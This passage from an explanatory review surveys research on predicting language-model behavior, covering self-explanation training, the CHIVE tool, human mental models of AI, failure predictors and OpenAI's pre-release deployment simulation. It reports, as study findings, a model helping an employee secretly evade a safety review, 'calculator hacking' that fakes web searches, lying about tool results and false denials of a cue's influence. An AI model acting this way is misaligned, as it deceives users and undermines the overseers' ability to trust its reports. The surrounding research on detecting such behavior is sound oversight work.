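The gains on planted cues carried over well to new subject matter. Hase and Potts trained a smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, on MMLU questions with cues, then tested it on three datasets it had not trained on. Its G-mean rose from 0.55 to 0.90 on science questions, from 0.36 to 0.64 on everyday ethics and from 0.25 to 0.72 on medical exam questions. The method also worked with kinds of cue left out of training.

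The training largely failed with cues that argue against an answer, such as a fake programmer's comment marking one option as incorrect. Hase and Potts trained Alibaba's Qwen3-235B on four of these dissuading cues. On the training questions, the simulator eventually detected the cues' influence perfectly. On new questions with the same four cues, the G-mean rose only from 53% to 57%, compared with a rise from 34% to 72% for cues that favor an answer. Hase and Potts suspect that language models generally handle negation poorly.

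A developer who looked only at the training questions would have seen a perfect score. The new questions covered ordinary topics and used identical cues, so rarity did not cause the failure. The result does show that training can make a model predictable on its training examples while barely affecting its predictability on others that a person would put in the same category.

Hase and Potts also saw no transfer between planted cues and generated questions, so they trained separate models for the two. Training on only one kind would therefore leave an existing failure on the other in place. They do not report that training on one kind made the other harder to predict, so the result is not evidence that training created a new failure.

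A smaller experiment suggests why transfer is hard. In the usual setup, the cue is in the question the model reasons about, so the model can mention it. When Hase and Potts moved the cue to the counterfactual question, the model had to describe how it would respond to a cue it had not yet seen. Its reasoning might discuss a comment in the answer key when the counterfactual question contained a professor's opinion, which gave the simulator no useful information.

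This matters for rare inputs because the unusual feature is generally absent from the inputs an observer has already seen. The pharmacy assistant might honestly explain its advice about a missed tablet without indicating what it would do if a customer took two. It would be unreasonable to expect every explanation to cover every such case.

### Finding unexpected behavior with CHIVE

Planted cues make it easy to find out what caused an answer, but they are artificial, and Hase and Potts acknowledge that their tests are not tied to any particular danger. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) looked instead for surprising behavior that occurs without planted cues. Their automated system, CHIVE, mostly uses real conversations between people and chatbots from WildChat, a public dataset.

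CHIVE has the model under study answer each prompt 30 times. An investigator, usually Claude Opus 4.6, reads the answers and flags any behavior it finds unexpected. It then edits the prompt to find the cause, collects new answers and measures how often the behavior still occurs. An investigation for the evaluation data involves roughly 10 to 15 such edits. A separate judge then checks whether the experiments support the investigator's explanation.

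In one case, a user asked Gemma 3 27B to explain a short program. It contained a function whose inputs were named "max" and "min", but the code used the first as a multiplier and added the second to the result. With inputs of 10 and 2, the function returns whole numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma misstated this range in 26 of 30 answers, but in only 1 of 30 when the investigator renamed the inputs "a" and "b" and changed nothing else. With the original names, an observer who expected Gemma to follow the arithmetic would have mispredicted most of its answers.

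Each investigation supplies up to four claims that a particular edit would change how often the behavior occurs by at least 30 percentage points. Karvonen and colleagues count a claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points, count it as false if the change was at most 15, and leave it out otherwise. The false claims are hard to dismiss because each describes an edit the investigator thought worth trying.

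Three filters then remove claims that would make poor test items. One drops claims with a vague cause, another drops edits whose effect does not recur when a second agent makes them, and the last drops edits that changed several things at once. Karvonen and colleagues give the example of a story whose heroine changes from Sarah to Anna after trivial changes to the prompt, which they do not expect anyone to be able to predict. For Gemma, the filters and a step that balanced true and false claims reduced 4,433 claims to 1,294.

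The filters make sense for comparing explanations, but they remove some of the behavior that is hardest to predict. The same is true of Chen and colleagues' decision to discard follow-up questions that an explanation did not settle. Here, however, the discarded claims are available for checking. When Karvonen and colleagues repeated their main tests on the full set of claims, scores were a few points lower for Gemma, but the conclusions stayed the same.

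### Interpretability tools gave no advantage

Karvonen and colleagues first used the claims to test three tools that read a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing a text. An activation oracle is a model that answers questions about the activations, a natural-language autoencoder describes them in words, and a sparse autoencoder breaks them down into features, each with a short label. In earlier studies, these tools had helped investigators uncover behavior that researchers had deliberately trained into a model.

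The simulator was Claude Opus 4.8, which read the conversation and estimated the probability that each claim was true. In some conditions it could also consult one of the tools up to five times. The score was the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen true claim receives a higher estimate than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5. For Gemma, Opus 4.8 scored 0.814 from the conversation alone and between 0.808 and 0.812 with the tools. The tools did not help GPT-5.5 either, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's score fell from 0.793 to 0.654 with one of them.

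The tools' output often included both the feature that the edit would change and the behavior in question, but rarely connected them. Among 479 claims in which the edit did change the behavior, the natural-language autoencoder's output included an explicit statement of the causal link for only three.

The average barely changed because two opposite effects nearly cancelled out. With the natural-language autoencoder, Opus 4.8 became more likely to predict that an edit would make no difference. Its accuracy rose from 74% to 81% on edits that had no effect and fell from 73% to 63% on edits that changed the behavior. A tester worried about surprises would care most about the edits that changed the behavior.

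These results do not rule out other tools. Karvonen and colleagues did not let the simulator change the model's activations, since that would come close to running the experiment the simulator was supposed to predict. They also note that behavior deliberately trained into a model tends to leave obvious traces in its activations, while the causes of natural behavior are ordinary features of the prompt.

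### Training models to predict themselves

Karvonen and colleagues then trained Qwen3-8B on about 37,000 claims about its own behavior and Qwen3.5-397B on about 40,000. For each claim, the model saw one of its conversations and a description of an edit, and predicted, yes or no, whether the edit would change its behavior. Opus investigated the smaller model, but the larger one investigated itself, so the larger model's improvement could not have come from copying a stronger investigator.

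This trains the simulator and changes the system's behavior as little as possible. In one variant for the smaller model, a penalty kept its ordinary responses almost identical to those of the untrained version but did not improve its predictions. The experiment therefore tests whether skill at prediction carries over to new inputs, not whether behavior becomes more regular.

Both models improved substantially on investigations they had not trained on, including those based on prompts from a different source, PETRI, an automated tool that puts a model through long scenarios designed to bring out misconduct. On every set, the trained models came within 0.03 AUROC of Opus 4.8.

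With the filters removed, the trained simulators did slightly better than Opus 4.8 on claims from WildChat, by 0.015 for the smaller model and 0.033 for the larger. Most of their advantage came from claims with vague causes, which the filters would have discarded. Training on specific examples may therefore teach a simulator regularities that even a strong outside model misses.

Training also helped with planted cues, which the training data had not targeted. For moral dilemmas in which the user stated an opinion, Qwen3-8B before training always predicted that removing the opinion would change its answer. After training, it predicted a change in 82% of the cases where removing the opinion did change its answer and in 9% of those where it did not.

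The larger model's improvement was less useful in practice. Its AUROC rose, so it ranked cases better than before, but it still seldom answered yes. When the user's opinion had an influence, the model identified it only 11% of the time, up from 0%, so a user who asked directly would usually have received a false denial. On exam questions with planted cues, it identified the cue's influence in 45% of the cases where there was any, up from 19%.

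Karvonen and colleagues also tested whether a model has an advantage in predicting itself. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on the same claims about Qwen, then trained both on the same claims about Llama. Neither model predicted itself better than the other model predicted it. At least in this test, the models seem to have learned from evidence that any observer could use.

### Explanations that help weak simulators and mislead strong ones

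Yes/no predictions are of limited use because somebody must already have thought of the edit being tested. A model that could explain its behavior in its own words might point to a cause nobody had considered. Karvonen and colleagues therefore used the same investigations to train both models to write a full report that gives the causes of a behavior and the experiments supporting them.

In tests with planted cues, the larger model correctly judged whether to attribute its answer to the cue in 68% of cases, compared with 59% before training and 64% for Opus 4.8. The smaller model went from almost never attributing its answer to the cue to doing so most of the time, whether or not the cue had mattered, and its accuracy did not improve.

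For other behavior, Karvonen and colleagues gave the explanations to five simulators, from Gemma 3 12B to Opus 4.8. Explanations from the untrained models made no difference. Explanations from the trained models helped the weakest simulators but reduced the accuracy of the strongest. These explanations confidently named specific edits but were often wrong, so they misled strong simulators, which could already predict better from the conversation alone.

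Mayne and colleagues, by contrast, found consistent gains. Their models explained classifications of short, structured records, whereas CHIVE searches open-ended conversations for odd behavior and mistakes. Explanations may well be more reliable when a model behaves ordinarily. The CHIVE result seems more relevant to rare inputs, although its conversations were chosen for surprising behavior, not rarity.

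Whether the explanations help also depends on who reads them. A developer who used a weak model as the simulator would conclude that the training had worked, even though the same explanations could make a more capable overseer's predictions worse.

### Narrow and broad training data

Training on planted cues did not help Hase and Potts's models with general questions, but training on varied conversations did help Karvonen and colleagues' models with planted cues. The natural explanation is that a model that has seen only professors' opinions and marked answer keys can learn to look for just those cues, while one that has seen thousands of different causes has to learn something more general.

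The comparison does not establish this, because too much else differed. Hase and Potts trained models to write better reasoning, mostly using 1,000 questions per dataset. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to answer yes or no, using about forty times as many examples. Predicting the effect of an edit that is already specified is also easier than writing reasoning that will be useful for an unseen edit.

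The yes/no predictions and the written explanations came from the same collection of investigations, but only the predictions improved consistently. Broad data was therefore not enough on its own, and the form of the training target evidently matters too.

The training on planted cues worked across subjects, including medicine and science, after using only MMLU questions, but it covered a narrow range of changes to the input. If the pharmacy trained its assistant this way, the assistant's reasoning might reveal the influence of a customer's opinion even when the question was about an unfamiliar drug. That would be little reason to expect its reasoning about a missed dose to reveal how it would handle a double dose.

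### Rare and high-stakes inputs before and after training

None of these papers measured how well an observer could predict a model on rare, high-stakes inputs before and after training. The doctors' regions in the tree experiments include very sick patients, but Wu and colleagues report the agreement between tree and network as a single figure per dataset. Hase and Potts used medical exam questions, which concern serious matters, but the test was whether a planted cue had changed an exam answer.

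PETRI's scenarios come closer, since they are meant to bring out behavior that would be harmful in real use. In one case that CHIVE investigated, a model helped an employee secretly get around a safety review. The investigator traced this behavior to an instruction to be "direct, honest, and bold". But Karvonen and colleagues do not separate their results by how much harm a wrong prediction would do or how often the situation would arise.

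CHIVE also excludes some relevant cases because it investigates only behaviors that appear in at least 30% of the answers to a prompt. If the pharmacy assistant recommended an extra dose in one answer out of a hundred, there would be about a 74% chance that none of 30 answers contained the recommendation, and CHIVE would not investigate it even if one did. Karvonen and colleagues hope to include less frequent behavior, which would require many more answers per prompt.

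Evaluations can also miss rare prompts. An evaluation run started from 4,714 prompts, so a type of request that makes up one in 100,000 had less than a 5% chance of being included. The WildChat prompts also had to be at least 400 characters long, because shorter ones tend to produce simple, generic behavior. A message from a customer saying only that she had taken her blood-pressure tablets twice and asking about the evening dose would be well under that limit.

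The missing measurement would not be hard to make. A researcher could write 300 questions about doses, keep them and anything similar out of training, and have an observer predict the model's answers before and after training. If the observer's accuracy fell from 60% to 50%, the difference would be about 2.5 standard errors, even if the second test used new questions. The observer would have to stay the same, because otherwise the score could change when the model's behavior had not.

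## How people extend their expectations from familiar inputs to rare ones

People predict what a large model will do by watching it and forming a simplified picture of how it behaves, which psychologists call a mental model, rather than by working through its computations. The pharmacy observer's mental model may be little more than "it looks up the order and gives the date". For delivery questions, this works as well as complete knowledge of the assistant would, so he can't tell from his thousand correct predictions where it stops applying.

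In most research on mental models of AI, people predict only whether the system will be right, which is a coarser prediction than forward simulation requires. If a question has one correct answer, predicting that the system will succeed also predicts its output, but predicting that it will fail doesn't specify which wrong answer it will give. The main studies with people also date from 2019 to 2024, so their error rates are for systems that are now old.

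### Learning where an AI makes mistakes

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) had online workers play a game set on an assembly line. An AI called Marvin recommended whether to label each object defective, and the worker could accept the recommendation or press a "Compute" button to get the right label. Accepting a correct recommendation earned 4 cents, accepting a wrong one cost 16 cents, and pressing the button earned nothing, so accepting made money on average only if Marvin was more than 80% likely to be right. Because the game assigned defects by a random rule, workers could not judge the objects themselves and could earn well only by learning where Marvin made mistakes.

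In the simplest versions, Marvin was wrong about every object that fitted a short description, such as small circles, and right about all others. Workers improved with practice. They earned less when it took two descriptions to cover the errors (red squares and small circles, for example), and generally less when the objects had more visible features. If Marvin erred on only 70% or 85% of the objects that fitted the description and never on the others, workers still learned to make the best choice. If it erred on 85% of those objects and also on 15% of the others, the share of workers who chose well stayed near 50%. The payoffs may partly explain this result, because accepting Marvin's advice on the safer objects in that version earned an average of only 1 cent each, so a worker who always pressed the button gave up very little.

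One worker's record shows how a mental model can be wrong with little effect on the score. Marvin's errors were on small circles. After losing money on a small red circle, the worker started overriding Marvin on small red circles but kept accepting its advice on small blue ones, and lost money several more times before working out that color was irrelevant. If blue objects had been one in a thousand, the worker could have kept overriding Marvin only on small red circles for hundreds of rounds and still had an almost perfect record.

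Bansal and colleagues described Marvin's errors in terms of features the workers could see. With a language model, a person can read the whole prompt and still not know which features matter. Few observers would have guessed that Gemma misread a short program because two of its inputs were named "max" and "min". Errors that follow a rule can therefore look random, and results from the game suggest that people learn little from random-looking errors.

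### From one answer to the next

Workers in the game saw dozens of similar objects, but people who use a language model have to extend what they have seen to very different questions. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) calls the rule they use the human generalization function. After a person sees a model's answer to one question, the function gives their belief about whether the model will answer another correctly.

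To measure how people extend their expectations from one question to another, Vafa and colleagues asked people how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly, showed them its response to a second question, and let them revise their estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks, including school subjects, law, business and puzzles designed to be hard for language models. When the researchers paired questions at random, most people didn't change their estimate, so they ran the survey in stages. After each stage they trained BERT, a small language model, to predict which pairs would change people's estimates, and drew most of the next stage's pairs from the ones it predicted would. They collected 18,972 examples.

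People's revisions were partly predictable. On 492 new pairs, BERT reached an AUROC of 0.81 in predicting whether people would change their estimate, compared with 0.60 for a baseline given only whether the observed answer was correct. BERT also predicted that people would revise more often after seeing a wrong answer than after a right one.

The pattern often led people to make wrong predictions. After seeing Llama-2 70B correctly calculate an economic quantity, people became more confident that it could do basic arithmetic, but it got the arithmetic problem wrong. After seeing it correctly follow a series of position swaps in a soccer team, they expected it to solve an almost identically worded problem, but it failed.

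Vafa and colleagues then asked how much such errors matter when mistakes are costly. They scored people's beliefs as follows:

weighted accuracy = y × b + α × (1 − y) × (1 − b)

Here y is 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if it does not, b is the person's belief that it will, and α is the weight on the model's wrong answers. Someone who gave wrong answers this weight would use the model only when b was at least α / (1 + α), which is 50% for α = 1 and 99% for α = 99. BERT supplied the beliefs for 500 pairs of questions, and the researchers rescaled the scores to run from 0 to 1. At the 50% threshold, GPT-4 scored highest of eight models, at 0.569, and Alpaca 7B, a much weaker model, scored lowest, at 0.466. At the 99% threshold, Alpaca scored 0.392 and GPT-4 scored 0.379.

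Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can create false confidence, but the reversal is small. When α is 99, the score is close to the average of 1 − b over the questions the model got wrong. On those questions, people would have given each model a little over a 60% chance of being right, with GPT-4's chance only slightly higher than Alpaca's. Because the gap is so narrow and was estimated with a stand-in for people, it is weak evidence that better models mislead people more. There is firmer evidence that people expected success on many questions where the models failed.

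The theoretical argument is more persuasive. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, and its users realize this and give it only arithmetic problems. A second model can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus. Its users see it solve hard problems, so they give it all three kinds. If the three kinds are equally common, the second model gets a third of its work wrong and the first gets none wrong, even though the second is at least as good on every question.

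Predictability could have a similar effect. If a developer trains the pharmacy assistant to be very predictable on routine requests, its observer may come to trust his predictions about dose questions too. He would then rely on wrong predictions more often, even if the assistant's answers to those questions were no harder to predict than before. This is a conjecture, since Vafa and colleagues measured people's expectations of correctness, and did so after they had seen only one answer.

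### Perceived difficulty and actual errors

People also expect a system to succeed on questions that look easy. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, tested this expectation on 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families, released between 2020 and 2023. The models added numbers, unscrambled anagrams, named the largest city within a given distance of another, answered science questions, and reworked information such as schedules. Each question came in 15 wordings. Difficulty was scored from 0 to 100 using a survey of people's expectations, and the score was meant to be the percentage chance that an average person would fail.

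This score was useful because the models generally made more mistakes on questions that people considered harder. But there was almost no level of difficulty at which mistakes were improbable. No LLaMA model reached 60% accuracy even on the easiest questions. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mainly on questions of medium or high difficulty. It showed no clear gain on easy ones, although it was nearly perfect on easy science questions. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a user who has seen a model add very long numbers and is then baffled when it fails to add 3913 and 92.

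Later models' failures were also less obvious. The earliest models often produced output that did not answer the question, while later ones, trained to follow instructions, tended to give a plausible wrong answer instead. In a second survey, people judged whether the models' outputs were correct. They seldom accepted wrong answers to easy additions and to many of the anagrams, which are quick to check. On the other questions, they accepted wrong answers too often for any level of difficulty to be safe. They also did not reject more answers as the questions got harder, even though more of the answers were wrong.

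The models in the main study did not use tools or the long reasoning that is now standard. In a companion document, Zhou and colleagues collected similar failures from newer models, including o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but these are anecdotes, and those models are now old too. The findings about people are more likely to remain true. Rare questions don't always look difficult. Any pharmacist could tell the customer what to do about her evening tablet, so an observer who judges by difficulty will expect the assistant to be able to answer, but still not know whether it will advise her or refer her to someone else.

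### Simplified models that fail on new inputs

Researchers can examine what a simplified version of a neural network leaves out, which they cannot do with a person's mental model. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) simplified networks using common interpretability methods, then checked whether the simplified versions still behaved like the originals on new kinds of input.

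In the first task, a small network learned to complete sequences of nested brackets, with 20 types of bracket and up to 10 levels of nesting. To choose the right closing bracket, the network has to find the most recent bracket that is still open. It does this in its second attention layer, by comparing lists of numbers that represent positions in the sequence. Friedman and colleagues compressed these lists to a few main dimensions. With as few as four dimensions, the simplified network made the same prediction as the original nearly 100% of the time on sequences that reused bracket patterns from training with different bracket types. On new patterns, the original was still almost always right, but the simplified network's predictions differed considerably from the original's.

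The compressed numbers mainly recorded whether a bracket's depth was odd or even and lost finer distinctions between depths. That was enough for the familiar patterns, which were also shorter, but an observer using the simplified network would have underestimated the original. A different simplification, in which the network attended to a single earlier bracket, matched the original on new patterns but did slightly better on deeper nesting, so an observer relying on it would have overestimated the original there.

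The second task was predicting the next character of computer code. The networks were trained on Java functions and tested on functions in Java, JavaScript, PHP and Go. Friedman and colleagues simplified one attention head at a time and counted how often the simplified network matched the original's correct predictions. Agreement differed most between Java and the other languages when they simplified a head that helps to copy words from earlier in the function. For that head, agreement on repeated words was 75% in Java and as low as 61% in the other languages.

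Some shifts produced no visible gap, including deeper nesting in Java code and written commands that used the word "jump" in new combinations. The networks were also tiny by current standards. But the simplified versions' success on familiar inputs did not indicate which shifts would make them fail. The decision trees that Wu and colleagues fitted to medical networks are also simplified models, and their agreement with the networks applies only to patients from the same records.

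### Predicting errors since 2025

Since people are poor at this, researchers have tried to automate it. *PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025) trained programs called assessors to predict from a question's text whether a particular language model would answer it correctly. It paired 41 models, including GPT-4o, with 12 simple assessors each. On new questions from MMLU-Pro, the exam benchmark used to train the assessors, most did little better than guessing and a few reached an AUROC of about 0.7. They were less useful on BIG-Bench-Hard, a collection of different reasoning tasks. The model and assessor pairs that did best on MMLU-Pro were not the best on BIG-Bench-Hard, so a developer who chose an assessor by its score on familiar questions could have chosen the wrong one for unfamiliar questions.

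These assessors were deliberately basic and saw only the question. Others use the model's activations. According to *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026), a simple linear formula applied to the activations can predict whether the model will solve a mathematics or coding problem before it writes anything.

However, a good result may have little to do with the model in question. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) reports that a predictor using only fixed properties of the task reached an AUROC of 0.841 on a standard set of software repair tasks, which is within the range of systems that watch the AI agent at work. Predictors can score well by recognizing tasks on which agents usually fail, just as a simulator can score well by solving the question itself.

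People's habit of judging a model's ability by subject also leads to poor predictions. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) found that performance varied widely between prediction tasks drawn from the same dataset, so expertise in a subject did not explain the variation. Automated forecasters make a related mistake. *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models* (2025) examined the 100 largest errors in forecasts of benchmark scores and attributed 22 to assuming that a model's general abilities carry over equally well to every task.

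Asking the model itself does not yet solve the problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), every model tested was overconfident about its chances of success on 1,140 programming tasks, though the more capable Claude models tended to be less so. The researchers had turned off extended reasoning, though it might have improved the estimates. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) got better predictions of failure, especially on hard tasks, by asking models how much effort a task would take and how able they were to do it.

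In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026), an observer inferred a model's beliefs from some of its responses and used them to predict others. This worked better for more capable models, which suggests that greater capability can make a system more consistent and so easier to predict. But the new cases were of a kind the observer had already seen.

### Letting the simulator abstain

An observer doesn't have to predict everything if he knows where his mental model is unreliable, because he can say "I cannot predict this" and let a person handle the request. Pacchiardi and colleagues compare a self-driving system that always detects pedestrians by day but often fails at night with one that fails less often but at random. They argue that the first is safer because people know when to take over.

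A test that allows abstention needs two figures. Coverage is the share of items on which the observer makes a prediction, and selective accuracy is the share of those predictions that are correct. Suppose a tester gives three observers 900 routine requests and 100 dose questions. If they had to predict on every item, each would be right on 882 routine requests and 20 dose questions. The first observer never abstains. The second abstains on 90 dose questions and is right on 2 of the other 10. The third abstains on 90 routine requests that he would have predicted correctly.

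| Observer | Right | Wrong | Coverage | Selective accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never abstains | 902 | 98 | 100% | 90.2% |
| Abstains on 90 dose questions | 884 | 26 | 91% | 97.1% |
| Abstains on 90 routine requests | 812 | 98 | 91% | 89.2% |

The second and third observers have the same coverage, but only the second knows where he is unreliable. The ordinary simulation score does not reflect this knowledge because it counts an abstention as a miss. The first observer scores 90.2% and the second 88.4%, even though the first makes nearly four times as many wrong predictions.

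One remedy is to penalize wrong predictions more than abstentions. Marvin's payoffs, scaled down, give 1 point for a correct prediction, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for an abstention. Under these payoffs, the observers score 510, 780 and 420, and an observer does best by predicting only when he is at least 80% sure. The tester can require more confidence on high-stakes items by raising the penalty for wrong predictions.

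Another remedy is to set the error rate the tester will tolerate and measure how much coverage remains. Pacchiardi and colleagues have the assessor reject the questions it rates the model least likely to get right, then plot the model's accuracy on the rest against the share rejected. They call the largest share of questions that can be kept within the tolerance the predictably valid region. In the example, only the second observer meets a 5% tolerance, with coverage of 91%. For the assessors in *PredictaBoard*, this region shrank sharply when the tolerance fell from 20% to 10% and was close to zero below 5%, even on familiar kinds of question.

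A report has to give coverage alongside accuracy, because an observer who predicts only the easiest item can reach 100%. Chen and colleagues' precision has this weakness because it leaves out the follow-up questions that an explanation does not settle. The report should also give both figures separately for each region. The second observer's 97.1% accuracy does not reflect his performance on dose questions, where his coverage is 10% and he is wrong on 8 of the 10 he attempts. If a drug recall made dose questions half of all requests and he abstained on the same proportion of them, his overall coverage would fall to 55% and his error rate would rise from 2.9% to 9.1%, well above the tolerance. He would still do far better than the first observer, who would be wrong 41% of the time.

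Whether people can learn when to abstain depends on the kind of errors the system makes. Workers in the Marvin game learned when to press the button if the errors followed a simple rule, but only after losing money on small circles. Zhou and colleagues' participants could have answered "unsure" or rejected more answers to hard questions, but they often accepted wrong ones. Abstaining can help even when a model is poorly calibrated. In many tasks in *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction*, models' stated probabilities were unreliable, but their answers were more accurate when those probabilities were more extreme, so abstaining when the probabilities were middling would help.

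Rare inputs are harder because the observer may have had no chance to learn from a mistake on them, and may not notice that they are unfamiliar. The message about tablets taken twice uses ordinary words and resembles questions about a missed dose, and he may have correctly predicted the system's answers to those many times. He could decide to abstain on anything that mentions taking medicine, which would reduce his coverage only slightly if such messages are uncommon. But he would have to think of the rule in advance, and on a test made up of routine requests, an observer who would abstain on such messages gets the same score as one who would guess.

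## Tests built from real conversations and the behaviors they miss

A company that already runs an assistant can see in its logs what people ask it. If customers have written to the pharmacy about taking their tablets twice, the logs contain their messages in their own words. In June 2026, OpenAI published a method called deployment simulation, which uses such logs to test a new model before release (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*).

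### Replaying old conversations with a new model

Suppose the pharmacy wants to replace its assistant with a newer model. It picks customer messages at random from recent conversations, deletes the old assistant's reply to each one and everything after it, and has the new model write its own reply. A grader, which is another language model with fixed instructions, checks each new reply for a list of known misbehaviors, such as falsely claiming to have placed an order. A separate automated audit looks for misbehavior that is not yet on the list. After release, the pharmacy runs the same grader on the new model's real conversations and compares the rates of misbehavior with those in the test.

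The forecast for a misbehavior c is

r_c(X → Y) ≈ r_c(X)

The left side is the rate of c when the new model X replies to conversations from the old model Y, and the right side is the rate once X is in use. Because X writes only one reply per conversation, the method does not show how customers would react to that reply or what X would say next. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues found that simulating more turns did not noticeably improve the estimates.

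This is not a forward-simulation test, because the forecast comes from running the model and no observer predicts any individual reply. For help with violent wrongdoing, Williams and colleagues forecast 15.9 incidents per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4 and later measured the same rate, but that match doesn't help anyone predict how the model will answer a particular request.

Replayed messages appear in about the same proportions as people send them, so the test distribution is close to the deployment distribution. If an observer wrote down a prediction of each reply before the model generated it, the replay would become a forward-simulation test, and its score would estimate how well the observer predicts the model in real use.

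### How accurate the forecasts were

Williams and colleagues analyzed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, after removing identifying details. About 700,000 came from GPT-5.4 Thinking and about 200,000 from each of three earlier models in the GPT-5 series. They excluded business accounts, traffic from developers' own applications, conversations with file attachments, and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data in this way. They tracked 20 categories of misbehavior, including hateful content, unsafe advice about self-harm, and lying about the results of a tool.

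The team preregistered its forecasts for GPT-5.4, filing them before looking at the outcomes. It filed the first set on March 6, 2026, before the model's release. After the release, it made the replay more realistic and filed revised forecasts on April 20, a day before anyone on the team looked at the results. The team therefore made the forecasts in the main analysis without knowing the outcomes, but not strictly before the release.

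OpenAI's summary, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), reports a median multiplicative error of 1.5 across the releases. For a misbehavior that occurs 10 times in 100,000 replies, an error of that size means a forecast of either 15 or about 6.7. The largest errors were roughly ten times the median. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The forecast was 1.7 incidents per 100,000 replies, and the measured rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast.

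To find the cause of such errors, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. A faithful replay should reproduce the rates from real use, so any mismatch points to the replay environment and not to a change in what users ask. The environment caused most of the largest errors. Without its effect, the worst remaining error would have been about 2.5. They suspect that the replay ran on different software from the live service. They say they have since corrected this, but only forecasts for later releases can confirm the improvement.

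What users asked mattered less in this comparison, but it covered successive models in one product. Williams and colleagues warn that the method may not work for a new model with substantially new abilities or tools, since old conversations would not contain requests that depend on them.

Calculator hacking is also the only new misbehavior the method is known to detect. It first appeared with GPT-5.1. Williams and colleagues later audited a simulated release of that model and concluded that the audit would have detected the behavior in advance. They knew of no other significant new misbehavior in the ChatGPT traffic they studied. They treat this as limited evidence because it concerns a single, fairly common behavior and doesn't show that the audit would detect a rare one.

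Replaying the work of an AI agent is harder. An agent that edits files or sends network requests needs something to act on, but testers cannot run an unreleased model on live systems. For about 120,000 coding tasks from OpenAI's own staff, the researchers used a second model to simulate the tools' responses and a third to try to distinguish real work from simulated work. At first, the third model mistook the simulated version for the real one in only 11.6% of cases. The figure rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would produce, when the second model also had access to the original conversation, the code as it stood at the time, past tool responses and read-only network services.

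### Comparison with simpler forecasts

Before this, OpenAI relied partly on Challenging Prompts, messages from real use that had led earlier models to misbehave. Across three releases, the rate of a type of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The replay predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them, and Challenging Prompts did so in 7. Messages chosen because an old model handled them badly apparently don't predict well how often a new one will misbehave in ordinary use.

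The replay did less well against a baseline that assumed GPT-5.4 would repeat GPT-5.2's rates. Its forecast was better in 11 of 20 categories, and its average score on the preregistered measure was no better than the baseline's. The replay was close for lying about tools, forecasting a rise from 65 times per 100,000 replies to 198, when the measured rate was 207. It got the direction wrong for fabricated facts, forecasting a fall from 268 per 100,000 to 127, when the rate rose to 322.

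Williams and colleagues emphasize the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The replay was closer than a forecast of no change in 8 of those 11, but in only 3 of the other 9. Large changes matter most to someone deciding whether to release a model, but dividing the categories this way partly determines the result, because a forecast of no change is by definition wrong by a factor of at least 1.5 in the first group and by less in the second. Before release, nobody knows which group a category will fall into. A developer who assumed no change in calculator hacking would have been wrong by a factor of about 3, compared with 21 for the replay.

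After seeing the outcomes, the researchers also found and corrected two mistakes in their analysis that had both favored the replay. The replay still estimated GPT-5.4's rates better than Challenging Prompts did, but because of these late corrections, the researchers do not present this as a confirmed preregistered result.

### Replaying public conversations

Outside auditors don't have OpenAI's logs, so Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with 100,000 conversations from 2023 and 2024 in WildChat, the public dataset that CHIVE also draws on. Predictions from WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for predictions from recent private conversations. WildChat-based predictions of which of two models would misbehave less were right about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

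The companion post *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) reports that these averages hide a large difference between categories. In six categories involving tools or multi-step work, errors were about 37 times as large as in the rest. Such work is scarce in WildChat, where about two thirds of the sampled conversations have at most two user messages and 3% are a single greeting. As with the density-ratio bound, reweighting cannot help with situations missing from the logs.

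The logs only need to contain messages that trigger the misbehavior, though, not the misbehavior itself. GPT-5.1 engaged in calculator hacking on WildChat about as often as it had in real use, although the older models in those conversations had not introduced the habit. Similarly, the pharmacy could discover that a new assistant gives dangerous advice about double doses even if the old one always answered such questions well, as long as someone had asked one.

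Sheahan and Carroll also had 15 models from four companies reply to 10,000 WildChat prompts and ranked the models by how often a judge found a problem. For the 11 models that also appeared in a ranking based on PETRI, the two orders were almost identical (rank correlation 0.97). This is surprising, because PETRI's scenarios are designed to bring out serious misconduct and WildChat is mostly ordinary chat. Everyday misbehavior may predict how a model acts when the stakes are high. Or PETRI's overall scores may mostly reflect everyday faults, such as giving in to users too easily, in which case we can infer little about rare misconduct from the agreement. Sheahan and Carroll do not know which explanation is right.

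### The floor of one in 200,000 messages

OpenAI says that in its experiments the method could not be expected to measure behaviors that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. This floor follows from the size of the samples. For 200,000 independent replies, the calculation behind the rule of three gives:

| True frequency | Expected incidents | Chance of seeing none |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20,000 | 10 | less than 0.01% |
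| 1 in 200,000 | 1 | 37% |
| 1 in 2 million | 0.1 | 90% |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.02 | 98% |

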